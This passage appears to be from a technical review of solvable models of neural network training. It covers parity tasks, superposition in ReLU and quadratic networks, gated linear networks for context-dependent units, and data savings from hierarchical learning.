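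Another example concerns abilities that appear suddenly during training. A two-layer ReLU network had to learn many tasks, each of which asked for the parity of a few bits, that is, whether the number of ones is odd or even. The frequency of the tasks followed a power law. Nam and colleagues describe a model that receives the correct parity functions g_k(x) as inputs and learns only their coefficients, as products of two weights:

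f(x) = a_1b_1g_1(x) + a_2b_2g_2(x) + ⋯.

Each coefficient follows the S-shaped curve of a linear network's mode, and a task that appears half as often takes about twice as long to learn. Once calibrated on the first task, the model accurately predicted when the ReLU network would learn the next four as training time, the amount of data and the width increased. Nam and colleagues argue that the match arises because the network learns common tasks long before rare ones, so the tasks hardly interfere with each other.

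One objection is that these studies mostly find agreement where the nonlinearity has little effect. On symmetric data, a two-layer ReLU network without biases learns only a linear function. Small weights make a tanh network nearly linear. Word2vec has no activation function between its layers, and only its loss is nonlinear. The plateaus of linear networks and attention layers also show that a shared phenomenon is weak evidence for a shared cause.

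Defenders of the approach can reply that the conditions are part of the result. Simon and colleagues want a theory of learning to be explicit about where it breaks down, and the ReLU theorem does this by specifying the symmetry it needs. The comparison between linear networks and attention layers tested predictions that could have failed. Word2vec was widely used, and its features were not trivial despite its near-linearity, because their structure came from the text. The product of two signs shows that an account built from linear networks can describe how a network learns a nonlinear function, if each hidden unit responds to only one part of the data.

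This reply is convincing about the order and timing of learning, but less convincing about where features come from. In the parity experiment, the linear model predicts when the ReLU network learns each task only because it is given the parity functions in advance. It could not have found them from the bits, because each parity is a product of signs, which no linear network can learn.

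## Representations that require a nonlinearity

Deep linear networks cannot produce three kinds of representation that practical networks appear to use: more features than there are hidden units, units that respond to an input only in some contexts, and features built from simpler features. All three have solvable or nearly solvable models, each of which extends a linear or quadratic network and keeps only part of its exact solution.

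### More features than hidden units

An autoencoder has to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow hidden layer. Here, a feature is a single input coordinate, which stands for some property of the data. A linear autoencoder with m hidden units keeps the m directions along which the inputs vary most and loses the rest. Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), showed that a network with a ReLU at the output can represent more than m features if they are sparse, meaning that each is usually zero. They trained a network to represent five features of different importance in two hidden dimensions. It kept only the two most important features when they were dense, but stored more when they were sparse by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition.

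The smallest example has two features and one hidden unit. Let each feature independently be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The hidden unit computes h = x_1 − x_2, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only x_1 is active, the outputs are 1 and 0, because the ReLU replaces the −1 at the second output with 0. The network makes an error only when both features are active, since h is then zero. Its expected squared error is therefore 2p². The best linear autoencoder with one hidden unit has an error of p(1 − p), the variance of the feature it loses. The ReLU network has the lower error whenever p is below 1/3. At p = 0.05, its error is 0.005, compared with 0.0475 for the linear autoencoder.

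*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studies the same kind of network with many features, all equally important and equally likely to be active. In one experiment, an average of 50 out of 10,000 features were active. Narrow networks split these identical features into two groups, one with substantial weights and one with weights near zero. The first group always contained more features than there were hidden units, and it grew with width until the network represented every feature.

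To estimate where this happens, Guo and colleagues compare the cost of omitting a feature with the cost of representing it. Omitting it costs about its mean square, whatever the width. Representing it exposes its output to interference from the other active features, with a variance proportional to E/m, where E is the average number of active features. Negative biases suppress the interference, but they also shrink the outputs of features that are active. The two costs become comparable when m is of order

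E ln(n/E),

where n is the number of features. This is 265 in the experiment, times a constant of order one. Well below this width, the loss hardly depends on m. Well above it, the loss falls roughly as 1/m, whereas a linear autoencoder would still need 1,000 units to remove a tenth of the variance. If some features are active more often than others, the network needs to be wider to represent all of them, but the loss is lower.

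So a ReLU at the output is enough to restore superposition, but the model can no longer be solved exactly. Guo and colleagues treat the interference as Gaussian noise and describe the trained network without deriving the training dynamics that lead to it. Their model also only stores features and does not compute with them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit that computing with features in superposition takes more width than storing them, at least for certain families of sparse logical tasks.

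For quadratic units, the best arrangement has an exact formula. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, use the target v_1x_1² + v_2x_2² + ⋯, where v_i is the importance of feature i, and a quadratic network with fewer hidden units than features. The features are independent with mean zero, variance one and fourth moment k. If w_i lists the weights from feature i to the hidden units, and the network has the best constant offset, the expected loss is

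(k − 1) Σ_i (|w_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)².

The first sum is the error in the squares x_i². The second comes from products x_ix_j, which the target does not contain but which appear when features share hidden units. For example, a unit that responds equally to x_1 and x_2 produces x_1² + x_2² + 2x_1x_2, up to a constant factor. The 2x_1x_2 term adds little error if the two features are rarely active together, and sparse features have a large k.

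Consider a network with one hidden unit and two features, each with importance 1. Dedicating the unit to one feature leaves half of the target's variance unexplained. Sharing it between both leaves a fraction 2/(k + 1), where k is the kurtosis of each feature, and this is less than half when k exceeds 3. Features that are nonzero 10% of the time, with values spread uniformly around zero, have k = 18, so sharing leaves 10.5% of the variance unexplained.

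For Gaussian inputs, k is 3, and sharing brings no benefit. Nearly all the exact results on quadratic networks in earlier sections assume Gaussian inputs, so superposition could not have had an advantage in those settings. When k is above 3, Scherlis and colleagues find that the most important features each have their own dimension of the hidden layer, the least important are not represented, and those in between share dimensions. The features that share form one large group spread over many units. In the ReLU autoencoder, they often form small groups instead, such as two features on opposite sides of one dimension, which are easier to interpret.

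Sparse inputs are therefore enough for quadratic networks to show superposition. But Scherlis and colleagues solve only for the minimum of the expected loss. The formulas for finite datasets rely on Gaussian inputs, so they do not apply directly to sparse inputs.

### Units that respond only in some contexts

In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) train networks to list an object's properties in a given context. One input coordinate identifies the object and another identifies one of three contexts. Some properties hold in every context and others in only one.

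A linear network cannot learn this task, because its output is the sum of a term for the object and a term for the context. Suppose a canary has some property only in context 1 and a rose never has it. The correct outputs for "canary in context 1" and "rose in context 2" add up to 1, and those for "canary in context 2" and "rose in context 1" add up to 0. A linear network's outputs for the two pairs always have the same sum, because both sums contain the same four terms.

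Jarvis and colleagues describe the ReLU network that learns the task as a gated linear network, in which gates switch linear units on or off for each input. A ReLU multiplies its weighted sum by 1 if the sum is positive and by 0 otherwise, so any ReLU network can take this form. The description simplifies the analysis only when many units are on for the same inputs. Each such group forms a pathway, which learns like a linear network from the examples for which it is on.

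For one hidden layer with small, balanced and aligned weights, and one mode per pathway, the strengths follow

τ du_p/dt = 2u_p(s_p − D_p1u_1 − D_p2u_2 − ⋯).

Here s_p is the strength of the mode in the examples for which pathway p is on, and D_pj measures the input correlation over examples for which both p and j are on. Pathways that are never on together learn independently, while those that are sometimes on together reduce the error left for each other to learn.

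A pathway with a stronger correlation grows faster, and this can determine which gates a ReLU network develops. Jarvis and colleagues illustrate this with four examples whose labels are the product of the signs of the first two coordinates, up to an overall sign. The third coordinate is Δ or −Δ depending on the label, so a linear boundary is enough whenever Δ is positive. A pathway that is on for both positive examples has a correlation of strength Δ/2, because their first two coordinates cancel. A pathway that is on for a single example has a correlation of strength √(2 + Δ²)/4. The two strengths are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. In simulations with 128 hidden units, the ReLU network followed whichever gated network learned faster. When Δ was below about 0.82, it therefore learned a nonlinear boundary even though a linear one would have worked.

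In the context task, four pathways reproduce the ReLU network. One is on in every context, and each of the other three is on in two of the three contexts. No unit is specific to a single context, a pattern that neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Together, the units can still predict a property that holds in only one context. For instance, the always-on pathway could predict a property of context 1 in every context, while the pathway that is off in context 1 cancels that prediction in the other two.

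The predicted loss, outputs at several stages of training, and relative positions of the hidden representations closely matched those of the simulated ReLU network. A gated network with a separate pathway for each context learned more slowly and did not match the ReLU network. Sharing pathways across contexts speeds up learning because a pathway that is on in more contexts learns from more examples. With four and five contexts, the matching gated network again had one pathway always on, and each of the others was off in only one context.

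Jarvis and colleagues treat the gates as part of the dataset, so the equations do not predict them. In the one-hidden-layer cases, they specify gates that stay fixed from the start of training. They also propose finding the gates by clustering the activity of a trained ReLU network, but this requires training the network that the theory is supposed to explain.

Jarvis and colleagues can narrow down the candidate gating patterns for this task. For example, a hidden unit cannot be on for object 1 in context 1 and object 2 in context 2 but off for the other two combinations, because the same four weights would need to have both a positive sum and a sum of at most zero. They rule out most other patterns with similar arguments and compare the last two by simulation, so their claim that the gates are unique rests partly on numerical evidence.

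A second hidden layer removes this restriction, but the network again developed pathways that were on in two of three contexts. Its first hidden layer was on for every input and so acted linearly. The timing varied across 100 runs because the weights did not always align with the modes in the same way. The gated model reproduced the typical loss curve and a similar spread, but no longer predicted individual runs precisely.

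Gates restore context-dependent units while keeping much of the mathematics of linear networks. However, someone has to supply the gates, and the resulting model explains little unless it has few pathways. If every unit had a different gating pattern, the gated network would be as hard to interpret as the original.

### Features built from features

A linear network with an added layer still computes weighted sums of its inputs, but a second quadratic layer can produce polynomials of degree four by composing quadratic functions. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses such a composition to measure how much data a hierarchical method can save. In the simplest version of the target, the first layer computes hidden features h_1, h_2, …, each a random quadratic form in d Gaussian inputs. The label is a weighted sum of the terms h_i²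 − 1. The weights have random signs and sizes a_i that fall as i^(−γ), scaled so that their squares add up to 1.

A kernel with no preferred input direction cannot exploit this structure and needs more than order d⁴ examples. The hierarchical method first computes all products of two input coordinates, of which there are about d²/2. Each h_i is a linear function of these products, so the label has the form of a quadratic network's output with the products as inputs. The method then proceeds in three steps:

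1. It treats the products as a new input vector, subtracts their averages and rescales them. For each example, it multiplies the label by this vector's outer product with itself minus the identity, and averages the results. The leading eigenvectors of the average estimate the hidden features.
2. It estimates how the hidden features combine, which is now a problem with far fewer dimensions.
3. It fits the final output by ridge regression on a single number.

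The noise in the first average is of order √(d²/n), so hidden feature i stands out once n is well above d²/a_i². Wortsman Zurich and colleagues prove that the method finds the feature above this scale and fails if n is smaller by any fixed power of d. Ignoring constant factors, with 100 inputs, ten hidden features and γ = 1, this scale is about 15,500 examples for the strongest feature and 1.55 million for the weakest, compared with 100 million for the kernel.

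For γ > 1/2, the error falls as (d²/n)^(1 − 1/(2γ)). This is the rate that Defilippis and colleagues found for a quadratic network with one hidden layer, but with d² in place of d. As before, the error comes mainly from the weak directions still missing. The proof for this range covers only labels that equal the weighted sum. If the labels apply a further nonlinear function to that sum, the rate is a conjecture.

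In *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026) consider a target that combines d^ε hidden features through a random matrix. Counting parameters suggests that d^(2+ε) examples are enough, compared with d⁴ for kernels. They prove bounds on parts of the calculation, but only conjecture that the hidden features can be recovered from the leading eigenvectors. In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs and about √d hidden features, the error and the recovery of the features both changed near the predicted d^2.5 examples.

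These algorithms are not neural networks trained in the usual way. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, come closer with a target that projects x onto √d directions, applies a cubic polynomial to each projection, adds up the results and applies tanh to the scaled sum. Their heuristic argument gives the following numbers of examples for learning terms of different degree, up to constants:

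| Method | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | d² | d³ | d⁶ |
| One hidden layer | d^1.5 | d^1.5 | d³ |
| Two hidden layers | d^1.5 | d^1.5 | d^1.5 |

Training the first layer reduces the problem from d dimensions to √d. A network with one hidden layer still has to fit the whole function in those √d dimensions. A second hidden layer can learn the sum inside the tanh, which leaves only a function of one variable to fit.

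Dandi and colleagues prove that a special training procedure works for a class of such targets. The procedure trains the first layer on fresh data, gives the second layer one large preconditioned step, and then fits the readout. In simulations, they also trained the layers one at a time with standard gradient descent, which began to succeed near d^1.5 examples and reached a lower error than the best possible with one hidden layer.

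Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) study deeper hierarchies in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, using artificial sentences. The label is a symbol that expands into s symbols according to one of m rules. Each of these expands in the same way, and so on for L levels. Ren and colleagues prove that a convolutional network with L layers can learn to predict the label from about m^L examples, up to smaller factors. Earlier experiments and heuristic arguments suggest that shallow networks need about m^(s^L), but nobody has proved this. For s = 2, m = 10 and L = 3, these estimates are 1,000 examples for the deep network and 100 million for shallow ones.

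In the proof, the network is trained one layer at a time to predict the label from a short group of symbols. Groups that can replace the same parent symbol imply the same probabilities for the label, so the layer gives them nearly the same representation. The next layer then takes a shorter sentence as input. These representations substitute for the hidden symbols well enough for prediction, but the network does not recover the actual rules, which is generally impossible from sentences and labels alone.

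Training one layer at a time requires the label to correlate with low-level features before the higher layers have learned anything. A label given by the sign of a product of three hidden features violates this condition, for the same reason that a linear predictor fails on a product of signs. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves a similar result for residual networks, whose layers add their output to their input. The paper suggests that real datasets help by providing many detailed labels. Such labels could supply a direct signal for intermediate features.

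The reduction in data therefore depends on strong assumptions about training and, in some cases, on knowing the hierarchy. Ren and colleagues match their network to the known tree of symbols, and each of their training stages is a convex regression on fixed nonlinear features. Wortsman Zurich and colleagues also specify the hierarchy in advance. The proofs for hierarchical targets assume that layers are trained separately, which avoids the interaction between jointly trained layers that the mode equations describe for deep linear networks.
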